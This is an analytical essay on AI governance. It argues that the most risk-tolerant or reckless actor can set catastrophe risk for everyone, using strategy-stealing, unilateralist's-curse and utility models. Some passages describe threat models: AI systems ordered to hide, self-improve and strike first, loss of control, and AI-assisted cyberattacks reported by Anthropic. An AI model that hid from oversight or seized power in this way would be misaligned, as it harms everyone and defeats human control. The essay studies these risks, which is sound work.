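# When the most risk-tolerant actor sets the catastrophe risk for everyone

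## Keeping one's share and the risk everyone faces

In discussions of how to govern advanced AI, a principal is a person, firm or state on whose behalf an AI system acts. Every principal holds some share of the world's resources and influence, whether in money, land, computing power, votes or weapons. Much of the thinking about a future with many powerful AI systems starts from the hope that principals will keep these shares. If each principal has an AI that is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its principal wants, then a farmer, a bank and a medium-sized country might each end up with about the same share as before. Share preservation is the goal of making AI that has this result. The goal is modest, because a person can hold it without thinking the present shares are fair or agreeing with anyone else about what the future is for.

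Keeping a share, though, does nobody any good if the whole is lost. A catastrophe here means an irreversible loss that falls on everyone, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of control over AI systems. If one principal runs a 10% chance of catastrophe for its own gain, every other principal faces that 10% too, however well it guards its own holdings. A principal's risk tolerance is the highest probability of catastrophe it accepts for a given gain. Where principals can act alone, the danger to all of them may depend mostly on whichever has the highest risk tolerance.

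### Why a majority might keep its share

The best-known argument that principals can keep their shares is in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Christiano argues that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources and aligned AI of their own has an equivalent one. If humans form 99 such groups, and each gathers influence as effectively as the unaligned AI does, each should end up with as much as the AI has. Humans together should then keep about 99%, even though the AI is single-minded.

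The word "stealing" comes from game theory and is misleading. Christiano explains in the comments that an aligned AI uses whatever procedure the unaligned one would have used to find its plan, but the proceeds go to a different owner, so nobody has to spy on the unaligned AI and copy its moves. Humans want "flexible" influence, which they can decide how to use later, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. Christiano's 1% is a machine, but the same symmetry would apply to a ruthless company or state.

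The mathematics behind the argument is due to Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In Taylor's game each of *n* players picks an action, and there is some unknown fact *X* about the environment. Player *i* then receives a number of shares *sᵢ*, which depends on *X* and on everyone's actions. No player's shares can be negative, and for every *X* and every combination of actions

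*s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1*.

The game is also symmetric, meaning that if the players swap places, their payoffs swap with them. Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can then secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the shares in expectation, whatever *X* turns out to be.

To prove this, take *k* = 100. The majority splits into 99 teams, each the size of the minority, and each team independently draws its actions from the same probability distribution as the minority. By symmetry, the minority and the 99 teams have equal expected shares. The shares add up to 1, so the minority can expect at most one hundredth.

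The result is weaker than it first looks. The majority has to know the minority's strategy well enough to reproduce it, and Taylor calls this a major problem, since a good move in the real world depends on an actor's particular situation. A coalition without a majority can't guarantee itself more than a negligible fraction in every such game. So the theorem alone doesn't help a small principal, because its guarantee applies only to a bloc containing nearly everybody. The bound is also tight. One commenter pointed out that in some symmetric games a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players can't get more than half the value.

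The condition that matters most for catastrophe is that the sum equals 1 whatever the players do. They can fight over the total, but no move in the game destroys any of it.

Christiano treats the total as roughly fixed because what is achievable in the long run depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet affect. Present decisions change when anyone reaches those stars by decades, while astronomical changes take millions of millennia. Our decisions therefore matter mainly by changing how much weight different preferences carry, "or by causing extinction". Extinction, which the original mentions in parentheses, is a very large exception. Once some available action carries a probability *p* of catastrophe, the total is 1 with probability 1 − *p* and 0 with probability *p*. A principal can keep its old fraction of whatever survives and still lose, in expectation, a fraction *p* of what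 it had.

Lukas Finnveden made a closely related point in a comment on Christiano's post. Taylor's argument requires a zero-sum or fixed-total contest, in which one side's gain is always the others' loss, and the real world isn't one. Finnveden observed that small groups have less incentive than large ones to contribute to public goods, including "not increasing the probability of extinction", yet benefit just as much when the large groups contribute. A small group may therefore end up with more than its share by free-riding on everyone else's restraint.

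### Recklessness

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most important, in his view, is a failure to align AI at all. The eighth, "Recklessness", is the one that bears on risk tolerance. Some agents might not care whether the world is destroyed, and they could use productive but risky strategies that more cautious agents cannot copy. Christiano extends the point beyond extinction to other gambles, such as commitments that help in bargaining but might sacrifice part of the universe or do lasting damage. He usually thinks about the problem in terms of particular technologies that pose an extinction risk, and adds that reckless agents can compound it.

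A hypothetical case shows what "cannot copy" means. Suppose the world contains 100 units of resources and one principal holds 1 of them. That principal can rush out a technology that will win it 19 units from the others if it works, but that has a 10% chance of destroying everything. Its expected holding rises from 1 unit to 0.9 × 20 = 18, while the others' falls from 99 units to 0.9 × 80 = 72. The others are physically able to take the same gamble to win their units back, but they are unwilling to because each copy would add its own chance of catastrophe. They would have to give up either some of their share or some of their safety, and their aligned AI can't spare them that choice because it is acting on their own caution.

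Threats rely on a similar asymmetry, but Christiano treats them as a separate failure. A group with 1% of the world's resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half, and those who hold the other 99% have no equivalent threat. A reckless principal can take the risk without threatening anyone, and may sincerely hope that all turns out well.

### Whether accidents matter less than malice

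Christiano describes recklessness but then plays it down, because extinction is far easier to cause deliberately than by accident. He grants that fewer people are trying to kill everyone than are taking careless risks, but he thinks the difference is too small to outweigh how much easier it is to cause extinction on purpose.

The danger from malice is roughly the number of people who want a catastrophe times the chance that each succeeds, and the danger from recklessness is the number of people running risks times the chance that each causes a catastrophe by accident. Christiano gives no figures for any of these four quantities. If there were ten thousand reckless actors for every would-be destroyer, the two dangers would be equal only if each reckless actor were ten thousand times less likely to cause a catastrophe than each would-be destroyer.

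Whether that is plausible depends on the technology. With a pathogen, it seems reasonable to think that somebody aiming for the worst outcome is much more likely to reach it than somebody who leaks one by accident. This is far less clear for loss of control over an AI system, because the damage would come from the system pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, and no human has to intend the harm. In 2019, Christiano himself called the claim a contingent fact about technology that could change, and said he "could easily be wrong even today".

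The inference also has a gap, because recklessness could be a smaller danger than malice and still be a large one. The argument for worrying less about accidents is also a reason to worry about deliberate destruction. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, commented that if deliberate destruction is so much easier, then people who want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, should be listed as a separate failure, since they could build AI with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, and that this was maybe worth separating from recklessness.

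### Whether a majority can stop a minority

In the post's conclusion, Christiano gives another reason for calm, which applies to all the failures. A large coalition of humans doesn't have to match a minority's strategy, because "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". This seems to me the stronger reason, and it is how societies usually deal with dangerous conduct.

Stopping a gamble is harder than punishing a crime, however. The majority has to see it coming, agree that the danger is real, and act before the outcome arrives, using means that don't themselves threaten everyone. Christiano expects groups with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes eventually, since otherwise there would be changes they all preferred. Dai replied that this amounts to saying coordination is easy, at least in the long run, when it might be hard. Even if groups do eventually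 coordinate, they may do so too late to prevent an irreversible loss. Christiano includes a similar condition in his eleventh item, where he writes that agents without scruples about how they acquire resources could pull ahead "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous".

The 99-to-1 split also matters, because a leading AI developer or a nuclear-armed state may hold a modest fraction of the world's wealth and still be very difficult for the rest to restrain. Attack may also be easier than defence. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, as writing that "there is an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology". Amodei does think future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence.

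Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is much gloomier about enforcement. Herd assumes that alignment succeeds and that AI systems with general human-level abilities follow their owners' orders. As these systems spread, more people own one that can improve itself. Any owner can order theirs to hide, grow more capable and strike first, and Herd thinks the first to do so probably wins. This resembles a one-round prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each does better by attacking even though all would do better in peace. Herd argues that more ethical people are more timid about "committing or risking mass destruction", so they hold back from moves that could win, and the worst actor tends to move first.

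One commenter called Herd's position inconsistent, because a first strike that wins must also prevent rivals from building new AI, and well-meaning people could use that same capability to shut down dangerous projects early. Herd agreed that the capabilities are the same but doubted that decent people would use them in time, since the intervention would likely be bloody and they would put it off. In a later edit, Herd changed the forecast to say that the first groups to control such systems will probably try to stop the others, even if the attempt is risky.

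Even with that revision, the reassuring conclusion doesn't hold, because a government that risks nuclear war to halt a rival's AI project is also gambling on everyone's behalf, and the governments most willing to try will be those that accept the largest gambles. Herd's scenario assumes that an AI can hide and outgrow its rivals faster than they can find it, a strong assumption that he supports only with argument. He also thinks the world could survive for a while with a handful of such systems under a few governments, and points to the nuclear standoff, which has nine participants. If he is right, the number of actors is a large part of the problem.

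### More actors, larger acts, less time

AI directly affects that number, because it can supply skill and labour that a small group would otherwise lack. The clearest current evidence comes from computer crime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored teams and individuals. A hacktivist with stolen access keys, several profit-seeking individuals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against many victims. Anthropic estimates that each campaign would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

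According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), two people whom Anthropic described as undergraduates in Hunan, China, directed swarms of AI agents against roughly fifty organisations. In another case, criminals broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. Anthropic reports that a third intrusion went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, which leaves a majority little time to notice a problem, agree about it and step in.

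These are the most notable cases Anthropic found, and it says they aren't typical. Data theft is also far less harmful than a global catastrophe, and the thieves were malicious rather than reckless. But the same tools are available to someone who means no harm and wants to try something dangerous.

Evidence from biology is more mixed. In 2025 the organisation Active Site ran an eight-week randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on recovering a virus from genetic material. Some could use AI chatbots and others only the internet, and overall success rates did not differ significantly. One interpretation is that novices were still held back by a lack of hands-on skill, which text can't convey.

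Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks and found a less comforting explanation for the 2025 null result. In one task, 60 participants with chatbots got as far as requesting DNA fragments, but 27 of them used the wrong fragments in their last attempt and another 4 used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right fragments, which made the bench work look like the obstacle. The chatbots had frequently given bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so Rodriguez and colleagues infer that new trials could find a larger effect. That is a forecast, but the null result is now weak evidence that lack of skill will limit the number of capable actors.

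### Four sources of danger

An actor might cause a catastrophe for different reasons. If *q* is the actor's own estimate of the probability of catastrophe and *r* is its risk tolerance, then, malice aside, the actor goes ahead when *q* is less than *r*.

Misjudgement makes *q* too low. The actor may be as careful as anyone else and would stop if it knew the true odds. When several well-meaning actors can each act alone, the one that most overrates the project decides for everyone. This pattern is known as the unilateralist's curse.

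An actor with high risk tolerance has a high *r* even though they have the odds right and count everyone's losses. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure most diseases might accept a 10% chance of human extinction, knowing that they and their children would die too. Others would find that monstrous, even if they agreed on every fact.

Indifference to losses that fall on others also raises *r*, even in an actor with no taste for gambling. Suppose the 19 units that the earlier principal, with 1 unit out of 100, hopes to gain are new wealth, taken from nobody. If it counts only its own expected holding, it goes ahead whenever (1 − *p*) × 20 exceeds 1, so it accepts any probability of catastrophe *p* below 95%. Somebody who counted all 100 units would need (1 − *p*) × 119 to exceed 100, and would stop at about 16%. Both maximise expected value and differ only in whose losses they include.

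Christiano uses "recklessness" to cover both high risk tolerance and indifference to others. This works for his purposes, but anyone choosing a remedy needs to distinguish them. Better evidence helps with misjudgement, and making an actor answer for other people's losses helps with indifference. Neither will change the mind of a well-informed person who already cares about everyone and still thinks the gamble is worth taking.

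From outside, the sources can be very hard to tell apart. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz describes a scientist who asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for help with a grant application. The project, planned for a military research institute, would have engineered mutations to make the chikungunya virus more harmful as it repeatedly infected live animals. Such research can lead to vaccines, but also to a weapon or an accident. Anthropic could not establish the scientist's purpose, and it banned the accounts involved in this and similar research because missing a hostile project could lead to so much harm.

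Malicious actors differ from the rest because they want to cause harm. They aren't accepting some probability of catastrophe in return for something else, so the concept of risk tolerance doesn't apply to them, and almost everyone already agrees that they should be stopped. There is no such agreement about a laboratory, company or government that doesn't want a catastrophe but is willing to risk one.

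## Models in which actors misjudge a risk

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) illustrate the curse with an imagined case in which twenty nations could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the harms and goes ahead, which affects the whole world.

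The outcome depends on the most favourable of twenty estimates, and the most favourable of many estimates tends to be too favourable. This is so even though none of these nations is greedy and the twentieth may be as good a judge as the rest. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and overpays.

### How the chance of a mistake grows

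Each of *N* actors could carry out an act alone. Let *V* be the act's true value to the common good, which is negative if the act would do harm and is the same whoever carries it out. Each actor sees only the sum of *V* and a random error, which is independent of the other actors' errors, and acts if that sum is positive.

When *V* is negative, an actor abstains as long as its error is smaller than −*V*. Write *F*(*x*) for the probability that an error is below *x*. Then one actor abstains with probability *F*(−*V*), all *N* abstain with probability *F*(−*V*)ᴺ, and the chance that somebody acts is

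*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

Suppose *V* = −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor wrongly acts only if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. With five actors, all of them abstain about 42% of the time (0.84⁵), so the harmful act goes ahead 58% of the time. With twenty equally accurate actors, it goes ahead 97% of the time.

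Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper, that *P* approaches 1 as the number of actors grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the act is so bad that even the largest error couldn't make it look good. But *P* can rise slowly. If *V* is −3, three times the typical error, one actor goes wrong about 0.13% of the time, and at least one of twenty does about 2.7% of the time. So the curse is strongest for acts that are only moderately bad compared with how uncertain people are about them. This is little reassurance about catastrophe, because people's estimates of such risks can differ enormously, and 2.7% is a high chance of something irreversible.

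The risk also depends on how independent the actors' errors are. If all twenty nations rely on the same flawed climate study, their errors are correlated and the twenty may behave more like one. *N* is therefore better understood as the number of separate judgements than as the number of actors. Shared optimism can still cause even a single actor to misjudge the risk, but adding more actors who share it doesn't increase the danger much.

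The curse rarely prevents beneficial acts. Such an act fails to happen only if every actor is too pessimistic, and for *V* = +1 and five actors the chance of that is about one in ten thousand. If each of the five could instead veto the act, they would block it 58% of the time. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore lead to too little action instead of too much.

### Raising the bar for acting alone

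One response is for each actor to act only when its estimate exceeds a threshold *T* above zero. The chance that somebody acts is then 1 − *F*(*T* − *V*)ᴺ. When *V* = −1, keeping this chance at the single actor's 16% with five actors requires each to abstain with a probability of about 0.966, because 0.966⁵ is about 0.84. On the bell curve, *T* + 1 must then be about 1.83, so *T* is about 0.83. Twenty actors would need a threshold of about 1.38.

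This threshold restores the single-actor rate only for *V* = −1. For a mildly harmful act with *V* = −0.1, at least one of five actors using 0.83 goes ahead 62% of the time, compared with 46% for one actor with no threshold. Real actors don't know *V*, so they need a threshold that does well across the acts they might face. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when *V* is drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four, so actors in even a small group need to be much more cautious than an actor alone.

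To find this threshold, an actor has to know how many others could act, how large errors usually are and how common harmful acts are. It also has to trust that the others are using the same threshold. If four actors raise their threshold and the fifth does not, the fifth still goes ahead with the *V* = −1 act 16% of the time, and any chance that one of the other four goes ahead adds to the overall risk.

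### The principle of conformity

A stricter threshold is one way to follow a more general rule, which Bostrom and his co-authors call the principle of conformity. The rule applies when people acting for the common good can each take or block an action alone. Each should become less likely to do so, to the point where the group would no longer lean towards acting or blocking if everyone followed the rule.

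The most obvious remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning, then base their decision on the group's best joint estimate, which in the simple model is the average of their individual estimates. This is often impractical, since the actors may not know who the others are. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act, as when scientists who have accidentally made a deadlier virus are deciding whether to publish. People may also still disagree after hearing all the evidence and reasoning.

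An actor who can't talk to the others can still account for its own fallibility by asking what the act is probably worth if its estimate is the highest in the group, as an experienced bidder lowers a bid to allow for the winner's curse. Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that this will usually work, because people are poor at such calculations and real stakes can seldom be expressed as a single number.

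Their remaining proposal is moral deference, under which an actor keeps its own opinion but lets somebody else decide. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest person able to act may do so, the group makes mistakes only as often as one person would. Nobody is likely to adopt that rule, so they suggest deferring to existing laws and customs, or holding a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, an actor can imagine one and act only if it expects a majority to be in favour.

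For five actors in the simple model, these rules give the following results.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful act (*V* = −1) goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial act (*V* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | over 99% |
| One chosen actor decides | 16% | 84% |
| Each acts only if its estimate exceeds 0.83 | 16% | 99% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All estimates pooled | 1% | 99% |

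Voting does almost as well as pooling, although each voter reveals only a yes or a no. The bigger difficulty is deciding who votes. If only those able to act can vote, they may lean towards acting, because people who thought the project a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. Three laboratories could vote two to one for something that nearly everyone affected opposes. A country that intends to go ahead whatever the result arguably shouldn't have a vote, since it would influence the others without giving up any freedom of its own.

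Deferring to the law has a similar weakness. National laws can restrain the actors within a country, but the country most optimistic about a project is the most likely to permit it, so the curse reappears between governments.

The principle could also do harm if people are already too timid. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of doing anything new already hold people back, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that past unilateral acts may have done more good than harm. They add in the 2013 version that if the curse has been offsetting an excess of deference, removing it alone could make matters worse. The forum post exempts areas such as weapons technology, where it says people already understand the dangers. These objections are a reason to apply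 the principle selectively, especially to acts that nobody can undo.

### Whether rational actors escape the curse

The actors in the basic model are naive in that each follows its own estimate without considering what it can infer from nobody else having acted. According to another forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, informal discussions of the curse often overlook this, and rational actors would behave differently.

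The argument comes from the theory of voting. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models juries that must be unanimous to convict. One juror's vote can change the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, so a rational juror weighs the evidence as though they had. Jurors who reason this way may ignore their own doubts, and the paper shows that a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent person. When anyone can act alone, inaction requires unanimity, so an actor's choice makes a difference only if everyone else abstains.

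Suppose five scientists are each deciding whether to publish a risky discovery. Publication is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each scientist has an independent impression that is right 75% of the time. Each plans to publish if their impression is favourable. A scientist with a favourable impression reasons that her decision matters only if the other four stay silent, which would mean that all four had unfavourable impressions. Each impression shifts the odds by a factor of three, so with one in favour and four against, the odds are 27 to 1 that publication would be harmful, and she should not publish. With *N* scientists whose impressions are right with probability *c* above ½, the odds of harm are (*c*/(1 − *c*))ᴺ⁻² to 1. When there are three or more scientists, one who expects the others to follow the plan should therefore not follow it herself.

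Always staying silent doesn't work either. If every scientist did so, nobody could learn anything from the others' silence, and each would be right to trust a favourable impression after all. Randomising solves this problem. With fifteen such scientists, there is an equilibrium in which each one with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time, and no scientist can improve the expected result by changing plan alone.

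This is a large improvement on naive behaviour. A harmful paper would come out about 43% of the time instead of 99%, and that rate would stay close to 42% however many more scientists joined. But the group would also fail to publish a beneficial paper about 18% of the time. Averaged over good and bad papers, fifteen rational scientists who can't communicate would make the wrong decision in about 30% of cases, while a lone scientist following a single impression would be wrong in only 25%. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. The post calls rational unilateralists "still rather lousy" and recommends collaboration.

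In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) proved more generally that if actors have identical preferences, are equally likely to see any given evidence and can't communicate, the best strategy they could all follow is also an equilibrium. Armstrong added that they might do even better with different roles, as the fifteen scientists would. He also found that if the strategy involves randomising, a single actor can change those probabilities without making the expected outcome worse. Such an equilibrium seems fragile, because one scientist who starts publishing on every favourable impression does no expected harm, but if they all do it the curse returns in full.

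The rational escape therefore works only if each actor knows roughly how many others could act, regards their judgement as independent and about as good as its own, expects them to reason in the same way, and actually draws the inference. In a voting experiment by Esponda and Vespa (2014), *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, between 50% and 80% of participants behaved non-optimally, depending on the feedback they received, mainly because they struggled to extract information from hypothetical events. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) lists a similar result from a 1994 laboratory bidding experiment, in which the average bid was 3.78 and fully rational bidders would have offered about 3.00. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), bidders run by GPT-4o, a model that is now old, also fell for the winner's curse.

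By contrast, the forum post cites research in which firms bidding in federal auctions were impressively rational. But firms that bid often can learn from overpaying, and nobody can learn through repeated experience of an irreversible catastrophe.

### Armstrong's case for institutions

Stuart Armstrong, who proved the result about identical actors, later replied to the curse paper in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). He accepts the argument as true and asks where it matters in practice. He argues that society often manages the curse already, without anyone reasoning about it. For example, a single city could probably afford to start cooling the planet, but he thinks it very unlikely to do so over the world's objections, because countries have learned to settle such matters through long negotiations in which they also exchange information.

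Some institutions make use of individual error. Armstrong argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. A market economy likewise depends on entrepreneurs pursuing ideas that most people think are worthless, even though such ideas usually are worthless.

These examples work because somebody can still stop the project after the optimist has started it. The reply does not measure how often institutions succeed at this, and Armstrong names three areas where they may fail: improbable but extreme disasters, which happen too rarely for society to prepare well; fields with weak or corrupt regulators; and new technologies, which often have no regulation. In his view, future AI falls into all three, so its developers should not rely on their first judgement.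 He thinks large technology companies need to take particular care because they can release a product to many people at once, and a popular product may be hard to regulate away.

### What pooling information cannot settle

All of these remedies work best when the actors want the same thing. In the basic model, the actors disagree only about the size of *V*, a single number for the act's value to the common good. Enough honest conversation can resolve that disagreement.

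*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) describes a jury whose members can disagree even after sharing all their evidence. All three jurors want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and each holds one piece of evidence. Two of them will convict only if all three pieces point to guilt, while the third is less worried about convicting an innocent person and needs only one. If two pieces point to guilt and one to innocence, the third juror wants to convict and the other two want to acquit.

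Actors may also misreport their evidence when they confer. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) showed that a straw poll before the vote solves the jury's information problem if the jurors have identical preferences. If their preferences differ and everyone knows it, they can't be relied on to report honestly under any voting rule. Austen-Smith and Feddersen found that uncertainty about one another's preferences can restore honesty under majority rule, but never under unanimity. When anyone can act alone, refraining requires unanimity, so the same problem should arise. A cautious laboratory has a reason to exaggerate a danger, since this may hold back a bolder rival. It loses little by exaggerating because it can still go ahead itself if the evidence turns out well.

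Actors who share all their evidence honestly can still differ in how much risk they tolerate. Suppose five laboratories could each run an experiment that might cause a catastrophe. For the expected benefit, four would accept up to a 1% chance of catastrophe, and the fifth would accept up to 10%. The fifth at first estimates the chance at 12% and holds back. Then the laboratories pool their evidence and agree that the chance is 5%. The other four still refuse, but the fifth now goes ahead, so better information has led to an experiment that most of the laboratories opposed.

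Asking why nobody else has acted doesn't restrain the fifth laboratory either. In the voting argument, the others' inaction is evidence that one's own estimate is too optimistic. Here the fifth laboratory already knows that the others haven't acted because they accept less risk, so their inaction gives it no reason to doubt the 5%. A majority vote would still stop the experiment if the laboratory agreed to be bound by it, but it would need a reason to agree other than the possibility that it is mistaken.

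## Models in which actors accept different risks

If one laboratory accepts a 10% chance of catastrophe and its rivals accept 1%, it may be less averse to risk than they are, or it may ignore the losses they would suffer. A worked example shows how much each factor can contribute to the difference.

Suppose a hundred principals each hold one unit of wealth. One of them can start a project that destroys everything with probability *p*, and otherwise doubles that principal's unit and leaves the other 99 unchanged. Economists describe a principal's attitude to risk with a utility function, which assigns a score to each amount of wealth. The principal prefers the gamble with the highest expected score. Here the score for *x* units is *xᵃ*. If *a* = 1, only expected wealth matters. If *a* is below 1, each additional unit adds less to the score than the one before, so the principal is risk-averse.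 If *a* is above 1, each additional unit adds more, so the principal is risk-seeking.

Doing nothing has a score of 1. The project has an expected score of (1 − *p*) × 2ᵃ, since a catastrophe leaves the owner with nothing. The owner therefore goes ahead whenever

*p* < 1 − 2⁻ᵃ.

That limit is 29% for *a* = 0.5, 50% for *a* = 1 and 75% for *a* = 2. But the project turns the group's 100 units into 101 if it works, so the group's expected total is 101 × (1 − *p*), which falls below 100 once *p* exceeds about 1%.

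Ordinary self-interest accounts for most of the gap, since even a risk-neutral owner accepts a risk of up to 50%, while the group starts to lose at 1%. A strong taste for gambling widens the gap, but a moderately cautious owner (*a* = 0.5) still accepts up to about thirty times that 1%.

The gap narrows as the owner's share grows. If one owner held 50 of the 100 units and could double that holding, the expected total would fall only when *p* exceeded 33%, while a risk-neutral owner would still accept any risk below 50%. A small owner risks less of its own relative to what it endangers, so the same kind of project is more dangerous when a small owner runs it.

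### How much risk a cautious person would accept

*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), which uses the same family of utility functions, cites evidence that most companies seem to be at least somewhat risk-averse. That suggests an *a* below 1. But 29% may still be far too high for a cautious person. The score of the owner with *a* = 0.5 rises without limit as its wealth grows, whereas economists who study extinction often assume that utility levels off.

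In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) shows how much the acceptable risk depends on the utility function. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity, and society chooses how long to run it. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold at a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a more risk-averse function, under which even infinite consumption has only finite value, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

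The decision also depends on beliefs about the risk. If the risk of catastrophe is 2% a year instead of 1%, even the society with logarithmic utility should shut the AI down at once.

Jones sets the value of a year of life in the United States at six times a year's consumption. If his functions are applied to the doubling project with that value, an owner with logarithmic utility would accept a risk of about 10%, and the more risk-averse owner about 8%. Someone who added up the utilities of all hundred principals would accept about 0.1%. A realistic value for life therefore makes the owner much more careful than the square-root calculation implied, but it also makes the group more careful, and the owner still accepts about ninety times as much risk as the group would.

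People may also accept different risks because they stand to gain different amounts, and even someone who dislikes gambling may accept a high risk if the gain is large enough. Jones points out that extra consumption is worth more to the poor, who might therefore accept larger gambles than the rich. Longer lives make an even bigger difference. In a second version of his model, a society with the more risk-averse utility function accepts a one-off extinction risk of 4.9% for faster growth alone, and 29% if AI would also halve the death rate.

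Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much immediate extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept if advanced AI raised growth to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3%, the answer is 45% under logarithmic utility and 0.28% under the somewhat higher risk aversion that they consider realistic. (Their text prints the second figure as 0.0028%, but their table gives it as a fraction, 0.0028.)

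No such planner exists. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision, and suggest that these people's public appearances and careers point to an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Humanity as a whole might then act as if it enjoyed gambling, even though the average person does not. The suggestion rests on impressions of some public figures, whose risk aversion was not measured. If it is right, the effect could be very large, since moving from the realistic setting to logarithmic utility raises the accepted risk about 160-fold.

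Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, described himself as risk-neutral about the fate of the world. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything. Cowen (2024) recalls in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* that Bankman-Fried had just said that somebody who wants the greatest total welfare should be risk-neutral about it. Tsipursky (2022) reports that Bankman-Fried was willing to play the game repeatedly.

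A player needs an *a* above roughly 0.97 to accept the game even once. After ten rounds the expected number of Earths is 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is about 0.12%. Bankman-Fried was counting everybody's welfare, so his answer shows that someone can tolerate high risk without being indifferent to others. It also shows that expected wealth is a permissive standard for the group. Many people would consider even a 1% risk too high for one more unit.

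### Copying the project to keep a share

Now suppose that all hundred principals can start the same project, each with an independent 1% chance of destroying everything. If 99 of them go ahead and succeed, the share of the one that holds back falls from 1% to about 0.5%. Copying the others would restore its share but reduce everyone's chance of survival slightly, from 37.0% to 36.6%.

Copying is the better choice whatever the others do. Let *S* be the probability that none of the others' projects causes a catastrophe. A principal that abstains has an expected score of *S*, and one that copies has *S* × 0.99 × 2ᵃ. Because *S* multiplies both scores, it doesn't affect which is higher, and copying is better for risk-averse, neutral and risk-seeking principals alike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on a similar cancellation in its model of an AI race.

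If all hundred follow this reasoning, everything survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Each principal still has 1% of whatever remains, but its expected wealth has fallen from 1 unit to 0.73. An aligned AI that advised each principal separately would recommend the project to all of them.

Risk-neutral and risk-averse owners would all be better off if nobody gambled, so they have a reason to sign an agreement that binds everyone. Strong risk-seekers, those with *a* above about 1.45, don't have this reason because they would rather everyone gambled than nobody did. With *a* = 2, for example, a 37% chance of two units scores 1.46, while the starting position scores only 1.

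The 37% depends on the projects failing independently. If they all shared any hidden flaw, so that either all were safe or all were fatal, the total risk would stay at 1% however many principals copied. At the other extreme, if exactly one of the hundred were fatal and nobody knew which, catastrophe would be certain once they had all gone ahead. AI projects that rely on similar methods may well share flaws, which would make copying less dangerous than the independent case suggests. But competing companies and states have reasons to try new methods, and those could fail in new ways.

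### When one actor matters most and when numbers do

Independent risks combine through the chances of avoiding them. If actor *i* causes a catastrophe with probability *pᵢ*, the total risk from *n* actors is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *pₙ*).

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum in which each actor contributes −ln(1 − *pᵢ*), which is close to *pᵢ* when the risk is small. Comparing the most reckless actor's contribution with the sum of everyone else's shows whether that actor dominates.

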